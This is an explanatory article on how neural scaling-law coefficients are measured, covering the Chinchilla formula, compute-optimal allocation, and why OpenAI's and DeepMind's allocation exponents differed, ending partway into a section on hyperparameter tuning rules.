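# Measuring neural scaling-law coefficients: what it takes, how it goes wrong, and who can do it reliably

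## What scaling-law coefficients are and how they are estimated

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's performance from its size, the amount of data it trains on and the computation used in training. No accepted theory gives the numbers in the formula, so researchers estimate them by training models of different sizes for different lengths of time, recording each model's error and fitting a curve to the results. The fitted numbers are the scaling law's coefficients, and the ones that appear as powers are its exponents.

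Developers use scaling-law coefficients mainly to plan large training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers can typically train a very large model only once, so they have to choose its size and training data beforehand, based on smaller runs. If the coefficients are wrong, the large model will be the wrong size or perform worse than predicted. The paper is usually called "Chinchilla", after the 70-billion-parameter model that the DeepMind team trained to test its result.

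### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the first large study of language-model scaling, done at OpenAI, used web text that averaged about 1.4 tokens per word. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss, L, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better predictions. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0, while a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% (e^−2).

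N is the number of parameters, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. D is the number of tokens the model trains on. In the basic studies, a model is trained on each token roughly once, so D measures both the amount of data and the length of training.

C is the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues estimate it by counting. To process one token, the network multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, so a forward pass costs about 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much, or 4N. That makes 6N per token, and over D tokens:

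C ≈ 6ND

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations individually for models from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND. The approximation leaves out computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of more than 50 scaling studies, warn that it may fail for models with contexts of 128,000 tokens or more.

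### The formula and its five coefficients

The most popular formula comes from the Chinchilla paper:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which according to the formula would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model. A sets how large that penalty is, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as N grows. The third term is the penalty for having finite data. B sets its size, and β sets how quickly it shrinks as the number of tokens grows.

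Hoffmann and colleagues reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the fit had stopped too early, but the values are still useful for illustration. Pearce and Song (2024) give the exponents to more digits in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, as 0.3392 and 0.2849. With these exponents, doubling the model size cuts the size penalty by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data penalty by 18%. Halving the data penalty takes more than 11 times the tokens.

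For Chinchilla's own N and D, the formula gives a loss of 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142, or 1.92 nats. The first term, E, makes up nearly nine tenths of that. A bigger budget can reduce only the remaining 0.23 nats, which is why small errors in measured loss matter so much.

### Splitting a fixed compute budget

With a fixed compute budget C, a developer who trains a larger model must train it on fewer tokens. The compute-optimal split between model size and tokens is the one that gives the lowest loss. It follows from the formula in a few lines of algebra, which Pearce and Song write out.

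Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves N as the only free variable:

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6N/C)^β

At the lowest point the slope with respect to N is zero:

−αA·N^(−α−1) + βB·(6/C)^β·N^(β−1) = 0

Multiply through by N, move one term across, and recall that (6N/C)^β is just 1/D^β:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

So at the optimum the two penalties stand in a fixed ratio, whatever the budget. Collecting the powers of N gives N^(α+β) = (αA/βB)·(C/6)^β, and taking the root gives the optimal model size:

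N_opt = G·(C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The power a is the allocation exponent. The optimal number of tokens grows as compute to the power b = α/(α+β), and a + b = 1 because any growth in compute that doesn't go into a larger model must go into more data.

The data exponent β is in the numerator of the formula for model size because a large β means the data penalty shrinks quickly as data is added. Fewer extra tokens are then enough to keep the two penalties in balance, so more of the new compute can go into the model. E has no effect on the optimal model size. A and B affect that size at a given budget, but not how fast it grows with compute.

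The original Chinchilla exponents give a = 0.2849/0.6241, or about 0.46. The same algebra shows that, with an optimal split, the reducible loss L − E shrinks as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β), about 0.155 here. Ten times the compute therefore removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

### What the exponent does over a 1,000-fold increase

Small differences in the exponent a lead to large differences in optimal model size when compute increases a lot. If compute C grows 1,000 times, the optimal model grows by 1,000^a, which is about 32 times for a = 0.50, 155 times for a = 0.73 and 437 times for a = 0.88. DeepMind's team reported 0.50, while OpenAI's reported 0.88 before adjusting for batch size and 0.73 after.

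In this example, the training budget for a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens rises from 1.2 × 10^20 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The starting point is close to what the Chinchilla paper recommends for a model of that size. The last column uses the original Chinchilla coefficients.

| Allocation exponent a | Growth of model | Growth of data | New parameters | New tokens | Predicted loss |
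|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times | 32 billion | 632 billion | 1.98 |
| 0.73 | 155 times | 6.5 times | 155 billion | 129 billion | 2.04 |
| 0.88 | 437 times | 2.3 times | 437 billion | 46 billion | 2.12 |

All three models cost the same to train. A gap of 0.06 nats between the first two rows looks like nothing much, but because the loss falls so slowly with compute, a developer with the best split could reach 2.04 for less than a third of the budget. The 155-billion-parameter model also costs about five times as much to run afterwards. (The numbers lean on the Chinchilla formula being right, of course, so they can't settle which exponent is correct.)

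### Three ways to estimate the exponent

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways, from more than 400 training runs.

In the first, they trained models ranging from 70 million to over 10 billion parameters. They trained each size for four different lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute, which they smoothed. At each of 1,500 compute values, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had trained on by then. A power law fitted to these points gave a = 0.50.

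The second method fixes compute instead. At each of nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the team trained models of many sizes, adjusting the number of tokens so that every run used the whole budget. Plotting final loss against model size for one budget gives a U-shaped IsoFLOP ("equal FLOP") curve, because loss rises when a model is too small or when it is so large that the budget allows too little training data. The remaining steps, as described in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026), are to fit a parabola, L = p(log N)² + q(log N) + r, to each curve, take its lowest point as the optimal model size for that budget, and fit a straight line to log N_opt against log C. The slope of that line is a. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.49 on their main dataset, 0.50 on a dataset of web pages and 0.53 on one of computer code.

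The reason to fit a parabola to each valley, rather than simply pick its best model, is that the valley floor is very flat. Under the original coefficients, a model of twice the optimal size at the largest of the nine budgets ends up only about 0.012 nats worse than the best one. Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed at roughly 0.02 nats in their experiments, so the lowest point in a single valley could be lowest by chance. Fitting a curve through the whole valley averages away some of that noise, but it assumes that the valley is a parabola, which is only approximately true.

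The third method, the parametric fit (often "Approach 3"), fits all five coefficients (E, A, B, α and β) at once to the final losses of all the runs, without using the valleys. A computer searches for the values that bring the formula closest to the data, and the exponent a then equals β/(α+β). Hoffmann and colleagues measured closeness by taking the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and applying the Huber function, which squares small differences but counts larger ones only in proportion to their size, so that a few odd runs can't distort the whole fit. They set the boundary between small and large at 0.001, or about 0.1% of the loss, which is low enough that ordinary noise between seeds counts as large.

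The search algorithm, L-BFGS, starts from a guess and adjusts it until the fit stops improving, which may happen before it finds the best fit overall. The usual remedy is to start from many guesses and keep the best result. The grid in the Chinchilla paper has five starting values each for α, β and the logarithm of E, and six each for the logarithms of A and B, which makes 4,500 starts. This method gave a = 0.46.

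The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which Hoffmann and colleagues reasonably called comparable. But they wanted a model for the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and there the first method recommended 67 billion parameters and the third 40 billion. Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest IsoFLOP budget. This ratio, the compute of the predicted run over that of the largest run in the fit, is the extrapolation factor. The team also saw the optimal model size bend slightly below a straight power law at high budgets. None of the three methods allows for such a bend, which would mean that they all recommend models that are somewhat too large.

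The first two methods find the best split without needing a formula for the loss at every N and D. Li and colleagues advise this kind of approach when only the split matters, because the extra coefficients in a parametric fit make it noisier and harder to solve. Czech and colleagues list Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the users of IsoFLOP parabolas. The parametric fit has the advantage of also predicting the loss itself for any combination of model size and data, including for models deliberately trained on more than the optimal amount of data.

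### Training settings and false points

All of this takes the measured losses as given, but a run's loss also depends on its hyperparameters, the training settings that the experimenter chooses.

In each training step, the model predicts a batch of text, the backward pass computes which direction each parameter should move to reduce the loss, and the optimizer turns those directions into small parameter changes. Most language-model studies use Adam or its variant AdamW as the optimizer. The learning rate sets the size of the changes. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the loss fluctuates or diverges. The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes in each step. Bigger batches give a more reliable direction but leave fewer steps for the same data. For example, at Kaplan and colleagues' usual batch size of about 524,000 tokens, a small model with 200 million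 training tokens gets fewer than 400 steps.

The learning rate normally changes during a run. It rises from near zero over the first steps, called the warmup, because large updates tend to do damage while the network is still close to random. Later it falls, which is called the decay, so that the parameters can settle. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 steps of warmup followed by a cosine decay to zero. The decay has to match the length of the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the final loss was noticeably worse when they planned the decay for a run more than 25% longer than the real one. The loss partway through a long run is therefore a poor substitute for the final loss of a shorter run. Each length needs its own run, which is part of why scaling studies are expensive.

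The L(N, D) in the formula is supposed to depend only on the model's size and the data. A footnote in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the loss of the best architecture of size N, trained by the best possible method on D tokens. Nobody can measure that, so experimenters train one configuration that they hope is close to the best. Imperfect tuning pushes the measured loss above the true value, and averaging more runs of the same kind doesn't fix this because the error is always in the same direction.

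If every run's loss were too high by the same 0.1 nats, it would do little harm, because the parametric fit would return an E that is 0.1 too large but the correct exponents. An error that changes with scale is more serious. Suppose the original Chinchilla coefficients are true, and a researcher makes compute-optimal runs at 10^19 and 10^21 FLOP. Their reducible losses should be 1.23 and 0.60. If the smaller run is badly tuned and comes out at 1.33, the line through the two points is too steep, with γ = 0.172 instead of 0.155. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the line predicts a reducible loss of 0.27, when the true value is 0.30. Reaching the predicted loss would take about 1.7 times as much compute. If the larger run were badly tuned instead, the forecast would be too pessimistic.

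The allocation exponent a can be biased in the same way. Porian and colleagues describe how a fixed-length warmup can cause this. At a small compute budget, the model that should be best may need so few tokens that its training would end while the learning rate is still rising. Smaller models train on more tokens for the same compute, so they finish the warmup and reach a lower loss. At large budgets, the warmup is a negligible part of every run. The measured optimal size is therefore too small at small budgets and about right at large ones, so it appears to grow faster with compute than it does, and the estimate of a is too high.

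Li and colleagues note that the best learning rate and the best batch size both change with model size. A researcher who uses the same learning rate and batch size for every run will therefore usually have tuned some sizes better than others, even though the comparison seems fair and controlled.

### The stages of a measurement

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide the estimation of scaling-law coefficients into four stages: designing the set of runs, training the models, evaluating them, and fitting the curve. Bad tuning is an error at the training stage, but errors can enter at the other three stages too.

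Design means choosing the run grid, which is the set of model sizes and training lengths to use. Of the studies in Li and colleagues' survey that reported their number of data points, most used fewer than 50, and some as few as 4. Where the points lie also matters. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, D is always 20N, both penalties become functions of N alone, and no fitting method can separate the part of the loss that comes from model size from the part that comes from data. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) compares two kinds of grid, one in which size and data grow together and one in which they vary separately, using the Chinchilla formula and the same search limits for both. On Wikipedia text, the coefficient A came out at about 4.3 million with one design and 239 with the other.

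Evaluation gives each trained model a single number, its loss. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss on about 660 million tokens held out of training. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss. They argue that training text is as good a test as any because their models hardly ever see the same text twice. The loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer splits text. Kaplan and colleagues warn that the scale constants in their formula (the counterparts of A and B) therefore have no fundamental meaning, so it is risky to reuse them in a study with a different vocabulary.

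Fitting includes the search described above, where different starting points can lead to different answers, and also the choice of formula, which Li and colleagues treat as a stage of its own. Kaplan and colleagues used a different one:

L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

This formula has four coefficients and no E, so it implies that the loss would fall to zero with enough scale. The original paper acknowledged that this couldn't hold forever, since text is inherently somewhat unpredictable. The formula also puts model size and data inside one bracket, while the Chinchilla formula adds a separate penalty for each. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula that combines features of both. On a large published set of runs called Farseer, its error in extrapolating to larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's. It also did better in most of the other comparisons, although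 a modified Chinchilla fit beat it on the most distant predictions from the full set of runs.

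## Why OpenAI and DeepMind measured different exponents

OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 both measured how best to divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. OpenAI's allocation exponent was 0.88 as measured and 0.73 after an adjustment, while DeepMind's was about 0.50. In 2024, two groups showed that the usual explanation for the gap, which came from the related-work section of DeepMind's paper, was mostly wrong. The main causes were that OpenAI left part of the network out of its compute count and used a warmup that was too long and a batch size that was too large for small models.

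### What OpenAI ran and concluded

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Most runs used batches of 524,288 tokens, 3,000 steps of warmup, and a learning rate scheduled to reach zero after 250,000 steps, or 131 billion tokens. The team used the training curves to find the best model size for each compute budget, much as DeepMind later did in its first method, and found that this size grew as C^0.88, where C is compute.

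They knew that this number wasn't final, because the batch size was wrong for many of the runs. Above a certain batch size, called the critical batch size, adding more text to each batch mostly wastes compute. In their measurements it depended only on the loss, as roughly 2 × 10^8 / L^4.76 tokens. From this they estimated how much compute a run would have needed with much smaller batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

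At a loss of 5, the critical batch size is about 94,000 tokens, so a run at OpenAI's batch size could have reached that loss with about 15% of the compute it used. At a loss of 3, the critical batch size is about 1.07 million tokens, and the run could have used 67% of its compute. The adjustment therefore moves small runs much further down the compute axis than large ones. The same growth in model size then spans a wider range of compute, so the exponent falls to 0.73.

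With an exponent of 0.73, most extra compute goes into a larger model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". According to Porian and colleagues, the law influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020, and of several later models. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, also trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion.

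GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was smaller than OpenAI's own formula recommended. For its training budget of about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, the adjusted law gives a model of roughly 310 to 520 billion parameters, depending on the batch size.

In the original paper, Kaplan and colleagues also warned that their laws must break down by the point where two of their trends met. They estimated that data should grow as C^0.54 to avoid overfitting, which means learning the particular training text rather than language in general, but their allocation law had it growing with only half that exponent. They calculated that the two trends would meet at around 10^4 petaflop-days (8.6 × 10^23 FLOP) and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind soon used about two thirds of that compute to train Gopher.

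### DeepMind's answer and its explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues mostly used models with more than 500 million parameters, while many of OpenAI's had fewer than 100 million. Using their first method, they estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. For GPT-3's actual compute budget, the same estimates give a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens.

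DeepMind tested the two laws against each other with a training budget of 10^21 FLOP. The optimal model size for that budget was 4.68 billion parameters under OpenAI's law and 2.86 billion under DeepMind's. DeepMind trained one model close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and depth-to-width ratio, and the smaller model finished with the lower loss.

The more famous test was Chinchilla, which scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against 60.0% for the four-times-larger Gopher. This comparison is less controlled because Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (AdamW instead of Adam), a more precise stored copy of its weights and a slightly different mix of training text. DeepMind's own trials on a 680-million-parameter model show that the optimizer and precision changes help by themselves. Both tests are good evidence that OpenAI's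 recommended models were too large, but neither measures an exponent, which would require comparisons at several compute budgets.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind pointed first to the learning-rate schedule to explain why OpenAI got a different answer. OpenAI had read losses partway through runs whose learning-rate decay was planned for about 130 billion tokens. Those losses are higher than they would be if the decay had matched the shorter training length, so short training looks less effective than it is. DeepMind's team argued that this contributed to OpenAI's conclusion that model size should grow faster than data. They also noted that their own results bend slightly, so fits to very small models can give a different slope from fits to large ones.

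All of this was plausible, but the DeepMind paper shows only that a mismatched learning-rate decay raises the loss, not that it changes the exponent.

### Reproducing OpenAI's exponent and correcting it

Porian and colleagues first reproduced OpenAI's result, then corrected one thing at a time. Their study covers more than 900 training runs, with 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters and 12 compute budgets that double from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP. They trained on RefinedWeb, which is general web text like much of DeepMind's training data, and on OpenWebText2, which comes from pages linked on Reddit, like OpenAI's data.

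They used a more modern network design than OpenAI did, but matched OpenAI's batch size, warmup and decay. At each budget, they compared the losses of different model sizes and interpolated to find the size with the lowest loss. They repeated this with random noise added to the losses to see how far chance variation could move the result.

| Setup | Exponent a on RefinedWeb (95% interval) | Exponent a on OpenWebText2 | Best tokens per parameter across budgets, RefinedWeb |
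|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's recipe, reproduced | 0.835 (0.82–0.85) | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.706 (0.69–0.72) | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Warmup shortened as well | 0.602 (0.59–0.62) | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 (0.56–0.59) | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.497 (0.49–0.50) | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

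Each row keeps the corrections from the rows above it, except the last, which drops the matched decay. The runs behind the 0.602 also had practically no decay, so the effect of tuning is the drop from 0.602 to 0.497. On RefinedWeb, the compute count accounts for 0.129 of the gap, the warmup for 0.104 and the tuning for 0.105.

The reproduced OpenAI line fits its points slightly better than the fully corrected version does, so anyone who judged these experiments by their fit would have picked the wrong one. Its R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains, is 0.999, compared with 0.997 for the corrected version. The 95% interval for its exponent runs from 0.82 to 0.85, but that interval reflects the noise in the measurements and doesn't account for a fault that pushes all the small runs in the same direction.

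### The missing last layer

The last layer of a language model, called the head, turns the network's internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Processing each token involves multiplying by every parameter in the head. The embedding matrix at the input takes almost no compute, because the network only looks up a row for each token.

OpenAI left the embeddings and the output head out of its parameter counts. Excluding the embeddings was reasonable because, without them, models of different depths fell on a single line when Kaplan and colleagues plotted loss against size. Porian and colleagues suspect that OpenAI also excluded the head because its models used the same matrix for the embeddings and the head.

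Leaving out the head matters little in a large model but a lot in a very small one. The head makes up 8% of the largest model in Porian and colleagues' grid and 94% of the smallest, which has 5.17 million parameters with the head and 0.33 million without it. The next model up has 7.50 million with the head and 1.05 million without. It uses 1.45 times as much compute per token as the smallest model, but 3.2 times as much by OpenAI's count. At a fixed compute budget, the miscount therefore gives the smallest model 3.2 times as many tokens as the next one, when it should get only 1.45 times as many. This makes very small models look better than they are, so the line of best model sizes starts too low and rises too steeply.

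Leaving the head out of the parameter and compute counts is enough to explain part of the difference between the exponents. If the best model size grows as C^0.5, then from the bottom of the grid to the top it grows by a factor of 174 while compute grows by a factor of about 30,000. Without the head, the same models appear to grow by a factor of 2,495 and compute by a factor of 435,000. On log-log axes, a line through those two points has a slope of 0.60.

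Miscounting compute by a constant factor doesn't change the exponent. Porian and colleagues also leave out the attention operations, which a transformer uses to relate each token to earlier ones. These would add between 10% and 21% to the compute, with no steady trend across the grid, and including them gives similar exponents. But including them also raises the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's budget by about 16 billion parameters, and Porian and colleagues couldn't determine which count is better.

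### A warmup longer than the training run

OpenAI's 3,000 warmup steps use 1.57 billion tokens. The Chinchilla law recommends roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens and would finish training early in the warmup. Even a model with 78 million parameters would finish training just as the warmup ended.

At small budgets, models that should have performed best therefore did worse than smaller ones that got through the warmup. Porian and colleagues point out that this was visible in OpenAI's 2020 paper, where the best number of steps for many budgets was close to or below 3,000.

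Their correction sets the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters. A somewhat longer warmup works about as well. On a 108-million-parameter model trained for about 2.1 billion tokens, the rule gave a loss of 3.532, and a warmup four times as long gave 3.536. The loss got clearly worse, at 3.586, only when the warmup was 16 times as long and took up most of the run. Most of OpenAI's small runs spent most or all of their training in warmup at the budgets where those runs mattered.

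### Learning-rate decay explains little

DeepMind's team was right that OpenAI's shorter runs had almost no learning-rate decay. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the best run at any budget used fewer than 10 billion tokens. By that point, a cosine schedule planned for 131 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Giving every run its own full decay improved the losses, more so at larger compute budgets, but it moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, about a tenth of the total gap.

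The allocation exponent depends on which model size has the lowest loss at each budget, not on how low that loss is. If skipping learning-rate decay raises the loss of all the competing sizes by about the same amount, the best size stays the same. The final experiment is stronger evidence of this, since it reached an exponent of 0.497 with a constant learning rate.

DeepMind's explanation can be read more generously, because Hoffmann and colleagues wrote "schedule", and a learning-rate schedule includes the warmup as well as the decay. Porian and colleagues take them to mean decay because the experiment DeepMind cited in support varied only the decay, and because later papers understood the explanation that way. DeepMind's other remark, that OpenAI's models were too small, has held up better, because model size determines how much each of the actual faults matters.

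### One batch size for every model

With OpenAI's batch size, the best small models in the reproduction trained for only a few hundred steps. Smaller models again had an unfair advantage at low compute budgets, because the same compute let them train on more tokens and therefore for more steps.

Porian and colleagues used a sweep over the smaller models to choose new settings for each model size. The batch for the 5-million-parameter model fell to about 41,000 tokens, so it took nearly 13 times as many steps on the same text. The 901-million-parameter model got a larger batch than OpenAI's, about 1.3 million tokens. They lowered the learning rate steadily with size, from 0.013 to 0.0024. They also had to raise β₂, which controls how many past steps the Adam optimizer averages over to estimate the typical size of a gradient, the signal used to decide which way to move each parameter. Small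 batches give noisy gradients, so Adam has to average over more steps.

Porian and colleagues also used the tuned settings to test OpenAI's adjusted exponent. They kept the tuning but put the other two faults back, leaving the head out of the compute count and restoring the long warmup. This gave an exponent of 0.717, close to OpenAI's 0.73. This is perhaps the most convincing result in the paper, because it means the same faults explain both of OpenAI's numbers. OpenAI's adjustment had corrected for batch size rather well, and the remaining error in the 0.73 came from the compute count and the warmup.

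It also shows that a replication adds little evidence when it shares the original's method. Later in 2020, Tom Henighan and other OpenAI researchers studied models of images, video and other data, and found exponents roughly consistent with 0.73. They tuned their small models but, as Porian and colleagues note, kept the long warmup and the incomplete compute count. The agreement could have come from this shared setup as easily as from a real pattern across many kinds of data.

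Differences in training text can't explain much of the gap. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2 and suggested that better data favours larger models. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same dataset and suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text because the dataset is small.

### The same answer from algebra

Pearce and Song, at Microsoft Research and MIT, found part of the explanation by working out what OpenAI would have measured if DeepMind's loss formula were true. They then trained a few tiny models as a check.

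For that they needed to know how many parameters OpenAI's count omits at each size. A transformer with l layers of width d has about 12ld² parameters outside the embeddings. If designers keep the ratio of width to depth constant, this grows as d³. The embedding matrix has one row of length d per vocabulary token, so it grows only as d, or as the cube root of the rest. Writing N′ for the parameters that OpenAI counted:

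N = N′ + ω·N′^(1/3)

This fits DeepMind's published list of model shapes well, with ω ≈ 47,500. At that value, embeddings make up half the parameters of a model with about 10 million non-embedding parameters, and nearly all the parameters of a much smaller one.

Pearce and Song put this expression into the Chinchilla formula and solved for the best N′ at each counted budget. The result behaves like a power law only for very large or very small models. For large models, N and N′ are nearly the same, and the exponent is the usual β/(α+β). For tiny models, N is nearly proportional to N′^(1/3), so the size penalty A/N^α shrinks only as N′^(−α/3). That replaces α with α/3 and raises the exponent to β/(α/3+β). With the coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit of DeepMind's data, the exponent is 0.51 for large models and 0.76 for tiny ones, and it rises above 0.76 in between.

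OpenAI's models spanned this whole range. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 of them, from 790 counted parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted one straight line, as OpenAI had done. The slope was 0.78 with the corrected coefficients and 0.74 with DeepMind's original ones.

They trained five real models, all very small, with 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 with embeddings left out. They then kept the full count and changed the training method. Using one learning rate for every size gave 0.58, and choosing the best rate for each size gave 0.49. Adding one cosine decay per model gave 0.46. Switching to separate runs with six different decay lengths, as in DeepMind's approach, raised the exponent back to 0.49, although under DeepMind's explanation it should have fallen.

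The same simulation helps explain a second disagreement, over how fast loss falls with compute, C. OpenAI had the loss falling as C^(−0.057), while in DeepMind's formula the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.155), or C^(−0.178) with the corrected coefficients. The exponents differ partly because OpenAI's formula has no irreducible loss, so its exponent describes the whole loss rather than only the part that compute can remove. Fitting OpenAI's formula to the simulated small models gave exponents of −0.066 to −0.069, most of the way from DeepMind's exponent to OpenAI's.

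Both papers find that the compute count was a major cause, that the learning rate needs tuning for each size, and that decay isn't necessary for an exponent near 0.5. Pearce and Song's own analysis missed the effect of warmup. They report it as one of Porian and colleagues' findings, but they didn't test it themselves, and they list warmup schedules among the remaining differences that they expected to be minor. That expectation looks wrong, given the measured effect of about 0.10. They also set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, so they didn't address the larger raw exponent.

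In their simulation, the miscount alone raises the exponent to 0.74 or more, which would leave nothing for the warmup to explain. But the size of that effect depends on how small the models are, and theirs are far smaller than the smallest that Porian and colleagues used. The smallest simulated model has 790 counted parameters and about 440,000 in embeddings, roughly 100 times fewer in total than any model in DeepMind's list. Nobody knows whether the Chinchilla formula holds at that size. The measured contributions are therefore a better guide to how much each factor mattered, though the algebra does show that the miscount must change the exponent, whatever else went wrong.

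### Why small runs suffer most, and what more compute buys

All three faults matter less as models grow. The head becomes a negligible share of the computation, a warmup of fixed length becomes a small part of training, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the batch size and learning rate. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warmup and tuning the settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at their smallest compute budgets and made little difference at their largest. Because the errors are concentrated in small models, they change the slope of the fitted line, and the resulting error grows when the line is extrapolated to large models.

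This also explains how DeepMind measured an exponent close to 0.5 without an elaborate search for training settings. Hoffmann and colleagues took most of their settings from earlier work and rules of thumb, but their models were large enough that the choice mattered less. A group limited to small runs has to choose its settings more carefully.

The usual plot of loss against compute wouldn't have exposed the problem. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the curve from OpenAI's recipe nearly coincides with the fully corrected one, because the missing compute and the excess loss happen to cancel. They also found that a power law with an irreducible loss, fitted to the lower budgets, extrapolated well to the higher ones only in the tuned experiment, so a loss curve that extrapolates poorly may mean that the settings are poorly tuned.

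To test the effect of a larger compute budget, they refitted the tuned experiment several times with the largest budgets left out. As they added these budgets back, the estimate of the exponent became steadily more accurate and its interval narrowed. With the full set of runs, which used about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, the exponent was within 0.6% of 0.5. The best model size predicted for Chinchilla's budget, an extrapolation by a factor of about 23,000, was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

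That is impressive for a university-sized experiment, although the comparison is with DeepMind's law rather than with a large model they trained themselves. Their own check stopped at 901 million parameters. The RefinedWeb result may also make the method look somewhat better than it is. On OpenWebText2, the interval for the exponent runs from 0.49 to 0.54. Over a factor of 23,000 in compute, the two ends of that interval give model sizes that differ by a factor of about 1.65.

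### What remains open

Porian and colleagues list the scale of their runs as a limitation. The largest compute budget in their main experiments was less than a hundredth of DeepMind's largest IsoFLOP budget, so they can explain what happened in OpenAI's range but can't say much about the slight bend that DeepMind saw at high compute.

A more awkward limitation is that they tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla law recommends. Settings chosen there might favour models trained at that ratio, which would bias the result towards the Chinchilla law. They reply that OpenAI's original settings already suited small models on long training runs, since those got enough steps anyway, so tuning specifically for them shouldn't gain much. They also used intermediate losses from their sweep to estimate what perfect tuning at each ratio would have given. The exponent moved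 by less than 0.032, away from OpenAI's value.

The estimate is reassuring for models trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. The sweep has no data above 20, and Porian and colleagues filled in ratios up to 30 by assuming that the losses from imperfect tuning mirror those below 20. For longer training, the answer depends on that assumption and on their argument about steps. Settling it would require a sweep at higher ratios, and their sweep at a single ratio had already taken 642 training runs.

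## Hyperparameter sweeps and what tuning at every scale requires

Porian and colleagues made 642 tuning runs to cover only six model sizes. Tuning every run in a scaling study that thoroughly would take thousands of runs. Researchers instead tune small models, fit a rule for how the best settings change with scale, and apply the rule to everything larger. The published rules differ on how fast the settings should change and, in one case, in which direction. These differences usually affect the loss less than it might seem, because many combinations of settings work almost equally well.

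### Why the best settings change with size and data

The noise in a batch's gradient estimate shrinks as one over the square root of the batch size. Early in training, the gradient is large relative to this noise, so a small batch is enough. Later, the remaining improvements are small enough that noise can obscure them, so larger batches become worthwhile. A run with more data spends more of its time in this later phase, so its best batch size is larger.

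The best learning rate depends on the batch size, because a larger batch gives a less noisy estimate of the gradient, which allows a larger step. For Adam-type optimizers, the usual rule is to scale the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

The best learning rate depends on model size because of how Adam works. Adam divides each gradient by that gradient's typical size, so every parameter moves roughly the same distance per step. In a wider layer, each output adds up more of these small changes, and if they all push the same way, the output changes in proportion to the width. Keeping that change constant requires a learning rate proportional to one over the width. Since N grows as the cube of the width in models of a fixed shape, the best learning rate should fall roughly as N^(−1/3). This argument is rough, but some measured exponents are close to −1/3.

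How the best learning rate changes with D alone is the point on which the rules disagree most.

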